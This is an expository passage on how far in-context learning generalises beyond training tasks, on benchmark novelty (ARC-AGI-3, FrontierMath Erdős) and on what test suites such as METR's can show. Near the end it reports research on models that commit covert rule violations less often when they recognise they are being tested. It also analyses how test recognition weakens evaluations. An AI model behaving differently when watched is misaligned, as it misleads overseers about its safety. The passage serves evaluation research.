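| Weighted sums, no noise | about 120° |
| Weighted sums, noise variance 0.25 | about 135° |
| Yes/no answers instead of numbers | about 135° |
| Small nonlinear network, all 12 parameters on one sphere | about 60° |
| Small nonlinear network, a separate sphere for each layer | about 135° |

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers 94% of the sphere's surface, and one of 135° covers over 99%. If future tasks were spread evenly over the whole sphere, their environment would be at a total variation distance of only 0.06 from a 120° cap, so the simple bound for a change of environment would already limit how much the average error could rise. It would not limit the error on the excluded 6% alone, where the models trained on larger caps also succeeded. Coverage doesn't seem to set the threshold, though, because the threshold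 stayed near 120° with three inputs, where such a cap covers only 75% of the sphere. It was also the same for models with two, three and ten layers.

In these experiments, every training sequence came from a newly drawn task. To see how the size of the cap interacts with the number of tasks, Goddard and colleagues also trained models on fixed sets of 4 to 2,048 tasks. They combined ten set sizes with 12 caps and trained four models for each combination, 480 in all. They counted a model as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error. The results fell into three regions:

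- With too few tasks, the models learnt the training tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap.
- With many tasks from a small cap, they succeeded on new tasks inside the cap only.
- With many tasks from a large cap, they succeeded on both sides of the sphere.

The boundary of the third region ran diagonally, so the number of tasks needed depended on the size of the cap.

They also tested models on spheres of other sizes, keeping the same range of directions. Models trained on caps of at least about 45° generalised perfectly, in their words, to tasks with a radius below 1, but they don't claim success at any radius above 1. Smaller spheres are an easier test because the outputs are smaller. On a sphere of radius 0.1, always answering zero gives a mean squared error of 0.01, compared with 1 on the training sphere.

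### Why the best predictor for the cap fails outside it

Goddard and colleagues also worked out the best possible predictor for the training tasks. Like the predictor whose prior contains only the M tasks, it is a Bayesian learner that averages the tasks in its prior, weighted by how well they fit the examples. Its prior is uniform over the cap, so tasks outside the cap have zero weight regardless of the examples.

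They conclude that the predictor's estimate can never leave the cap. Strictly, an average of points on a cap can lie inside the sphere, but it still can't reach the task at the opposite pole. Every task in a 120° cap has a component of at least −0.5 in the direction of the cap's pole, so every average of such tasks does too, while the task at the opposite pole has a component of −1. The predictor's mean squared error on that task is therefore at least 0.25, however many examples it sees. Ordinary least squares can solve the same task exactly from ten noise-free examples.

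The Transformers that succeeded outside the cap must therefore have departed from the best predictor for their training tasks. Goddard and colleagues found that these models behaved much like least squares, which does not use the cap, although the models' error was not exactly zero after ten examples. Raventós and colleagues had found the same kind of departure above their threshold.

Goddard and colleagues report that even models trained on caps of only 45° beat the best Bayesian predictor on the far side of the sphere, but that predictor is easy to beat there. Their comparison assumes that it picks the task in the cap closest to the true one. For a 45° cap, that task is at least 130° away, which gives a mean squared error above 3, compared with 1 for a model that always answers zero.

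Departing from the best predictor increases the error very little if the cap is large. Without noise, the two methods make identical predictions on every task in the cap once they have seen ten examples. Before that, knowing the cap helps more when the cap is smaller. Before the first example, it reduces the expected squared error by 37% for a 60° cap, 7% for a 90° cap and 0.1% for a 120° cap. Training therefore does little to push a model with a large cap towards the specialised solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because with three inputs the reduction for a 120° cap is 6%, about the same as for a 90° cap with ten inputs, yet the threshold is the same.

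A guarantee for the training environment limits only the average error on tasks from the cap. Least squares and the Bayesian predictor can both satisfy the same limit, although only least squares solves every task on the sphere. A developer who picks the predictor with the lower error in the training environment will pick the Bayesian one, which fails outside it. The success outside the cap came from a bias in the network and its training method, which the theorems about IID tasks don't describe.

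Training for generality can reduce accuracy when examples are scarce. Models trained on caps of up to about 90° beat least squares on short sequences when tested inside those caps, because they had learnt where the answer was likely to be. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified Transformer whose training and test tasks come from different distributions. More diverse training tasks can improve or worsen its results, depending on how well the two distributions align. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a related trade-off. Training distributions with heavier tails, in which extreme cases are more common, help a model identify the right task after a shift, but they worsen generalisation when training data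 are limited.

### Directions that training left out

A cap of any size contains tasks that depend on each of the ten inputs. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied training that leaves some directions out completely. Their tasks had 20 weights. Half the training tasks used only one set of five directions and the other half used only a second set of five, so no training task mixed the two sets or used the remaining ten directions.

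They tested two models, a single-layer linear version of a Transformer, for which they could calculate the best weights exactly, and a six-layer GPT-2. On tasks that mixed the two familiar sets, the error of both models went nearly to zero as the number of examples grew, although such mixtures had probability zero in training. On tasks tilted out of the familiar directions by an angle θ, the error of the linear model approached

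10 · sin²θ

plus the noise, however many examples it saw. Always answering zero would give an error of 10 plus the noise. At 30° the model therefore kept a quarter of that error, and at 90° it did no better than a model that ignores the examples. GPT-2 showed the same pattern.

This agrees with the shared-structure bounds, which cover any task built from features that the training tasks used. It also fits an experiment by Hill and colleagues, cited by Goddard and colleagues, in which Transformers failed on tasks orthogonal to all their training tasks. Kwon and colleagues call the limit fundamental to in-context learning, which is a strong claim to base on one simplified model and one small GPT-2.

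They also suggest that the same condition explains why in-context learning sometimes appears to work outside the training distribution. It can't explain the 120° threshold, because even a 15° cap contains ten independent directions, so every task on the sphere is a combination of training tasks. Weak coverage of some directions can't explain the threshold either. A 90° cap covers all ten directions as evenly as the whole sphere does, because reversing the sign of a task doesn't change how strongly it uses each direction. The error of Kwon and colleagues' linear model depends on the training tasks only through this coverage, so training on half the sphere would give it the same best weights as training on all of it. But the Transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on half the sphere did worse on the other half. Solving the task at the opposite pole requires only reversing the sign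 of every answer to a familiar task, and these models had not learnt to do that reliably.

### Retrieving a task and learning one

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, examined how recognising an old task differs from learning a new one inside small Transformers. In one experiment, each task was a biased die, and the model predicted the next roll from the earlier ones. Other experiments used weighted sums of six inputs and sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Three tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the other 10%.

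Models trained on few rare tasks treated a new die as a mixture of old ones, much as the Bayesian predictor does, while models trained on many estimated the new die's probabilities from the rolls themselves. Yan and colleagues traced these two behaviours to two nearly separate parts of the model's internal state. They then disrupted each part in turn and measured how much of the examples' benefit was lost.

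| Experiment | First part disrupted: loss on common tasks | First part disrupted: loss on new tasks | Second part disrupted: loss on common tasks | Second part disrupted: loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Symbol sequences | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Weighted sums | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

At 100%, the model does as badly as if the examples had not helped. Disrupting the first part destroyed the models' performance on common tasks but had little effect on new ones, and disrupting the second part did the opposite. This is good evidence that a single model can contain both a store of old tasks and a procedure for learning new ones. A system's performance on familiar tasks may therefore depend mostly on a mechanism that does little for unfamiliar ones.

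Two details limit what this implies about diversity. Because the rare tasks always shared 10% of the data, adding more of them left less data for each. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per task fixed, the change to learning disappeared over the range they could test, so part of the effect of diversity may come from the model seeing too little of each task to memorise it. The new tasks were also the same kinds of dice, weighted sums or symbol sequences as the training tasks, and were new only because the finite training set had left them out.

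Yan and colleagues found a similar arrangement in 11 of 12 pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used tasks such as translating a word into French, and created new tasks by applying an unnatural change to the word or the answer. In these models, they observed internal states but did not intervene to test what those states cause.

### A change of family

Almost all these experiments draw their tasks from a single family. In Goddard and colleagues' main experiment, training and excluded tasks alike were weighted sums of ten normally distributed inputs. The excluded tasks were off-support, but the same textbook method solves all of them. A Transformer trained on a large cap of the sphere in effect learned a general procedure for weighted sums, and the experiment didn't test whether it could learn, for example, the product of two inputs or the largest of ten. In their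 nonlinear experiments, too, the training and test tasks came from the same small network with different parameters.

The results are less encouraging when test tasks use a different kind of rule to connect inputs to outputs. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Yadlowsky and colleagues in which Transformers largely failed after such changes, even when they had been trained on a variety of tasks. Kwon and colleagues cite experiments by Wang and colleagues on language data, in which in-context learning generally worked only within the training distribution. Both results come from small-scale or earlier work and may not apply to much larger models.

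A model can solve a different kind of task by combining familiar ones, as in the parity experiments of Abedsoltan and colleagues. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse this for a model that picks tasks in a Bayesian way. Such a model can't select an off-support task directly, but if someone supplies a plan that divides it into steps that are each a task the model knows, the model can select and carry out one step at a time. For example, a new kind of report might require the model to extract some fields, convert them, check the result and add up the totals, all of which it has done before.

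The final error is then at most the accumulated error of the steps. If each of 50 steps goes wrong 1% of the time and no step makes earlier errors worse, the final error is at most 50%. A single step that the model does badly, or that magnifies small mistakes, can make this bound useless. Tong and colleagues analyse how well a model executes a given plan, not how it would find one.

A model can be familiar with a task but not with the instructions for it. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", while in programming "revert" means "undo". A model may know how to write replies but never have seen "revert" used to ask for one. Suppose the instruction makes the wrong task 1,000 times as likely as the right one, and each worked example doubles the odds of the right one. Ten examples then cancel the instruction's effect, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But if each example also carries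 a misleading label that divides the odds by three, the net effect of each example is to multiply the odds by 2/3, so adding examples makes the right task less likely.

The theorem behind this depends on an assumption by Tong and colleagues about how the model extends what it has learnt to instructions that never occurred with the intended task. They need the assumption because Bayes' rule doesn't determine how a model treats such instructions. The training distribution doesn't determine this either, so a real model may behave differently.

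## Whether frontier models have met unprecedented tasks

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, learn first from much of the text and code on the internet and then from practice tasks that their developers select. Nobody can list everything this training leaves out, so people disagree about whether these models ever meet a task outside their training environment.

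### How much a broad corpus leaves out

Some think that almost every task given to a frontier model resembles tasks in its training data. That data includes textbooks, legal forms, chess games, repair manuals and working programs, so on this view the model can handle most requests by interpolating between examples it was trained on. If so, the critics are right that the guarantees don't cover off-support tasks, but such tasks hardly ever turn up.

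Some sceptics accept the premise and use it to argue against the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that language models without reasoning training can only memorise and interpolate, so they fail at new tasks, even elementary ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can adapt to tasks further from their training. But the foundation thinks they automate work reliably only where the model has broad knowledge of the field and answers could be checked exactly during training.

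Others reply that there are always new tasks. People invent file formats, laws and games after a model's training ends. More generally, if a task has 20 steps and each step is one of 15 familiar operations, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible tasks, far more than the number of documents in any corpus. Both sides can be right, because a corpus may contain every operation but almost none of the combinations. In the parity experiments, a Transformer handled new combinations of familiar parts but not a part missing from training.

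A corpus this large probably gives some small probability to almost any task people can describe in words, so very few tasks may be strictly outside its support. But a guarantee about average error is as uninformative for a very rare kind of task as for one outside the support, so the distinction doesn't help much. The breadth of the corpus therefore can't show how models handle unfamiliar tasks. The evidence has to come from tasks that there is good reason to call new.

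### New to the system or new to its developers

A task can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, distinguishes two abilities. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The two are the same if the developer is counted as part of the system.

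Suppose the firm with the spam filter had expected to open its Lisbon office and had added a translation step. The filter would then handle Portuguese messages although it had never processed one. This is system-centric generalization, but it results from the developer's foresight. The same is true of the fallback rules in world B. A system's success on a task its developers foresaw is weak evidence about its performance on tasks nobody foresaw.

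Sometimes a test task isn't new to the system. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from real software projects, and OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. Training on the problems raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so both high and low scores were hard to interpret.

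A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark without seeing its test questions. In the method the foundation describes, a model invents tasks similar to the public examples and solves them, a program keeps the solutions that pass an exact check, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind them. After millions of repetitions, these tasks can cover the space of possible tasks so densely that the model has little adapting left to do at the test. In the terms of Baxter's theorem, the developer has built an environment that includes the test tasks.

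The foundation believes that this happened, by accident or by design, to its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Part of its evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours, yet the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. This shows that the model had learnt a good deal about the format, but not that anyone had trained it on generated tasks.

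### A benchmark of unfamiliar games

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to be harder to prepare for. It consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine rules that the player worked out earlier. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the intentions of other agents.

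Humans can solve all the games in the sense that, for each game, at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level on their first encounter. The foundation dropped games that didn't meet this standard. A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a good first-time human player. The ratio is squared, so a model that needs ten times as many actions gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more.

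According to the April revision of the foundation's paper, the best model at release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the newer model scored 30.16%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated the games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections, which the researchers had not seen a model do before.

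In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before each reply.

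| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The games were the same in both columns, so the gap can't be due to how new they were. It mostly reflects how much of its own earlier thinking the model could use. The same is true of some earlier failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. The low scores in the spring were therefore partly a failure of memory, and not all of the rise since then is progress in dealing with novelty.

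Scores from the two harnesses are also easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers suspect the record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. But the harness features that ARC Prize describes would help with any long task, and they include nothing about the rules of these games.

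Astra's notes are the best evidence on whether it learnt the games or recognised them. The model recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand it made up as it played. Under the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. In another harness, where it could run code, it began one maze game by writing a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat, a model of the moving patrols, and a check of its predictions against what happened. A stored solution would not need these guesses and corrections, although writing a route-finder is a standard programming exercise.

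### Off-support or merely unseen

The foundation divided its games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Outside researchers normally have only the public games, which is why *Schema* (2026) reports results on those 25. The private games are harder and more varied, and they share few mechanics with the public ones. The foundation calls them intentionally out-of-distribution relative to the public set.

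That description fits someone who studied only the 25 public games. But relative to everything the foundation's studio makes, the private games look more like unseen tasks than off-support ones. The same developers built them on the same engine, with the same grid, controls and list of permitted ideas. The studio put the clearer and easier games in the public set instead of assigning games to the sets at random. Like the image classes in miniImageNet, the two sets are neither IID draws from one environment nor clearly separate environments.

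The foundation applied a practical test of novelty to its games. It considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. This test rules out little more than near-duplicates. Suppose that each game needs a 400-line program and that the two programs share 360 lines. A joint program needs 360 + 40 + 40 = 440 lines, which is only 45% shorter than 800, so the pair passes even though the solutions share nine-tenths of their code. Real pairs may share far less, and the designers also reviewed each concept by hand.

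The same choice of environment determines what Astra's result implies about further games. If the 55 semi-private games are a fair sample of what the studio would produce for its private sets, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of about 16.5 points, so Astra's expected score on another such game is at least 80% even at its weakest setting under the Provider Adapter. For a game from a different studio, with hidden chance events or goals that change during play, the number of independent units is one, and the inequality gives no limit. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have a tightly bounded format with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

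### What developers could learn from the format

The games were more familiar to developers in September than in March. Three were public from July 2025, when a preview competition began, and 25 were public from the full release. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* mentions over a million games played and describes an analysis of recorded reasoning to find where models go wrong. By late July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* included a self-reported score of 100% on the public games, from a system in which the model builds a working simulation of each game and tests it before using it to plan. A developer who read this material would know which model behaviors the benchmark rewards.

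An early experiment suggests that such knowledge transfers unevenly between games. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. Training on thousands of generated lookalikes would cover many more mechanics than a harness based on three games, and the foundation regards such training as overfitting to the domain.

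It tries to discount such gains on its official leaderboard by concentrating on systems that nobody has specially prepared. But it can't inspect what a company's model trained on, and its account of Astra doesn't discuss the subject. The evidence therefore fits either a model that has become much better at learning unfamiliar rules in general, or one that has become better at learning this sort of game because its training included many similar games. Astra's performance without the adapter is weak evidence of some general improvement, since a model drilled on the format should also have learnt to keep adequate notes for it.

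In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says Astra can "navigate and solve novel environments". He is probably right in the system-centric sense of "novel", unless the semi-private games leaked through the servers, which the foundation considers a small risk. His claim is harder to support in the developer-aware sense, because the developers knew the format, the scoring and 25 examples.

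### Problems without a known solution

Even when an open mathematics problem is public, its solution can't be in a model's training data, and developers can't have prepared the model with it, because nobody has solved the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a benchmark on this idea. Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult.

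A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the check is valid whatever the model trained on. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra solved five in less systematic attempts that cost over $220,000 in all. It solved one of those five in all six attempts, and two others in only one of three attempts each.

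One of the five problems dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For the powers of two, 1, 2, 4 and so on, the largest number is half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction had lowered this fraction to about 0.22. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works, because for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

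Memory of a published solution can't explain such a result, but the result may still contain no new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small tweak to existing methods that everyone had missed. Following the mathematician Terence Tao, they describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other end, it recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to real research. In the terms of the compositional experiments, this is a new combination of parts that may all be old. Experts can take a long time to judge where a given proof belongs on the spectrum.

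A failure is no easier to interpret, because a problem can be difficult without being novel. Mathematicians had failed on all 68 problems too. Writing a proof in Lean can also take more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an AI proof about distances between points in the plane, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines of Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, including the two from the fixed-budget run. So at least 15 of the 66 problems that Astra missed within the budget were solvable within three months, with or without AI, and its failure on them was not a sign that they required something entirely foreign to its training.

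Many of the new solutions came from a single release in October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems. Counting each family as one solved problem gives a success rate of about 9%, but the true rate is lower because some manuscripts report only partial progress. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that three manuscripts without Lean proofs have already been withdrawn. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating claims that a single agent solved problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model. His doubt is about how the model got the proofs, which doesn't affect the correctness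 of those that pass Lean's check. Hundreds of proofs have passed, which is strong evidence that models can go beyond solutions in their training data.

It is uncertain how far this extends to other fields. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) observed in August that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from Erdős's problems. The October release covers many more areas, but all of them are in mathematics, where the literature is extensive and a checker can give exact feedback. Astra's agent could also consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. These are almost exactly the conditions under which the foundation expects reasoning models to succeed.

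Epoch AI also maintains a set of unsolved problems for which a program can check a proposed solution. Its *FrontierMath* page states that anyone can buy access to these programs and that OpenAI is the only buyer so far. The programs contain no solutions, but developers with access can get feedback on their attempts.

A problem may also stop being novel once its solution is public, because the solution may enter the training data of later models. As of late October, no model that Epoch had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, which was before any of the solutions appeared. For later models, Epoch plans to remove the problems solved before each model's cutoff. Removing all 17 solved problems would leave the 51 that no attempt had solved, so a falling score might only mean that the set had become harder.

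### Unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions outside mathematics that were new but not famous. They were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. One was how to understand and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. The findings weren't on the web, so the agents could not look them up or remember them.

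Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the internet. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. Nearly all of the surveyed co-authors had expected them to fail at this work.

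The agents failed at the parts of research that can't be checked exactly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dismissed promising hypotheses based on small, hand-picked data sets and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying another approach.

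The details suggest that the task the agents failed was not unprecedented. Their first hypotheses were similar to those the human researchers started with, so the questions were not alien to what the model had learnt. Training data contain thousands of machine-learning papers, so writing one is among the more familiar kinds of task. The agents also used their time poorly and committed to ideas too early, which would harm any six-day project, whether or not its question was new.

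Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the study has limits. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Both models are older than Astra. To test whether novelty contributed to the failures, one could give the same agents equally open-ended questions whose answers were published well before their training ended. If they did much better, the likely cause of the original failures would be that the answers were missing from their training data. If they did just as badly, the problem would lie in long, loosely defined work in general, and the failures would be little evidence of what happens when a model leaves its training environment.

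## What can be trusted on a task without precedent

People have to decide whether to rely on a model before researchers agree on how far its abilities generalise. Their evidence is usually a record of tests, sometimes with a record of use. What they can conclude from it depends on how the tests were chosen and how the next task relates to those tests.

### A test suite as a sample of tasks

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 tasks at random from some environment, and a finished system fails none of them. If the system's failure rate in that environment is p, its chance of passing them all was (1 − p)^1000. That chance is below 5% for any p above about 0.3%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. If the system passes all n tasks, the upper limit is close to 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3.

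The limit for one kind of task depends on how many tasks of that kind the suite contains.

| Tasks passed without a failure | 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in the next 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 228 | 1.3% | 13 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 92 |
| 5 | 45% | about 450 |

A suite of 1,000 tasks with only five long ones can support a strong claim about the average task but almost no claim about long tasks.

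Passing every test also limits the risk of failure for only a limited number of later tasks. If the tests and the later tasks are exchangeable, the chance that a system passes n tests and then fails at least one of the next k tasks is at most k/(n + k). (If exactly one of the n + k tasks is a failure, the chance that it is among the last k is k/(n + k), and several failures are even less likely to all be there.) After 1,000 tests, this bound is 5% for the next 52 tasks and 50% for the next 1,000. To keep the bound at 5% for the next million tasks, the developer would need 19 million tests.

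These limits hold only if later tasks are drawn in the same way as the test tasks. If a developer picked test tasks that are easy to score, the limits apply only to tasks of that kind.

### A suite that ran out of long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon with a well-known suite of tasks that newer models have nearly outgrown. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

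The version of the task suite that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. By March, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the width of that interval to a nearly saturated suite. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

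The time-horizon scale is also in doubt. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, estimated that correcting for errors in the task lengths might reduce the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that extra human time added hardly any difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating past the longest tasks requires an assumption about how difficulty grows there.

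Running the model more often on the same task doesn't help, because results vary mostly between tasks. Six runs of one task are much closer to one observation than to six. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The suite is also not a random sample from a defined environment. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15 for the January version, and it thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. With the new suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. Developers can also affect the sample. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the old suite had only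 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and that their topics were public. A company that trained on similar topics, even unintentionally, could lengthen its model's measured horizon.

In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Longer tasks extend the suite's range, but a stronger model will outgrow that range too, and tasks that need expert judges are expensive to collect in large numbers.

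A 50% success rate is also far below what most serious uses require. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of a given length, a developer needs it to complete 299 tasks of that length without a failure. That is nearly ten times as many tasks as METR had above eight hours. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon, and adds that broken tasks would strongly affect the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect system can't be expected to score above 99%.

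### How use departs from testing

Real tasks are often longer and messier than test tasks. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, because each is self-contained and can be scored by a program. It found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. Time horizons also vary between fields. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

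Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models complete far shorter tasks in internal work at OpenAI and Google than extrapolations from benchmarks predict, citing figures the companies have released. Naam is an outspoken critic of such forecasts, and internal work at two AI companies is an unusual sample. But the gap he describes is plausible, because a benchmark that needs automatic scoring will favour clear-cut tasks.

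High-stakes tasks are missing from tests for a different reason, which is that a failure would do real harm. Developers test on copies and simulations instead, so the most consequential tasks are the least likely to be in the sample. A limit on the failure rate also doesn't limit the damage. If a failure costs $10 million, a 0.3% failure rate means an expected loss of $30,000 per task.

Users change the conditions too. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, observes that no team of testers can find everything a model will do once the whole internet has access to it, so judging a model before release "necessarily involves extrapolation". Testing on random prompts measures how common failures are, but a user who wants a failure will search for one. If one prompt in a thousand gets past a model's safeguards, a user who tries 1,000 independent prompts has a 63% chance of finding one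 that works.

An agent tested alone receives no messages from other copies of itself, but when thousands of copies are deployed together, its input may consist largely of such messages. The agents' actions then help determine their next tasks, so the environment depends on the system being tested, which Baxter's model doesn't allow.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported training two models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in tests fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for one model. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that recognising this made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear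 outside tests.

If a model can recognise tests, the useful sample may be much smaller than the number of tests. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them. Only the other 100 show how it would behave in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate there is 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests set no limit. Testers usually don't know how many it recognised, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. This is the same problem as in worlds A and B, except that the test tasks differ from later ones in what the model notices about them.

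### When the test conditions are not what they seem

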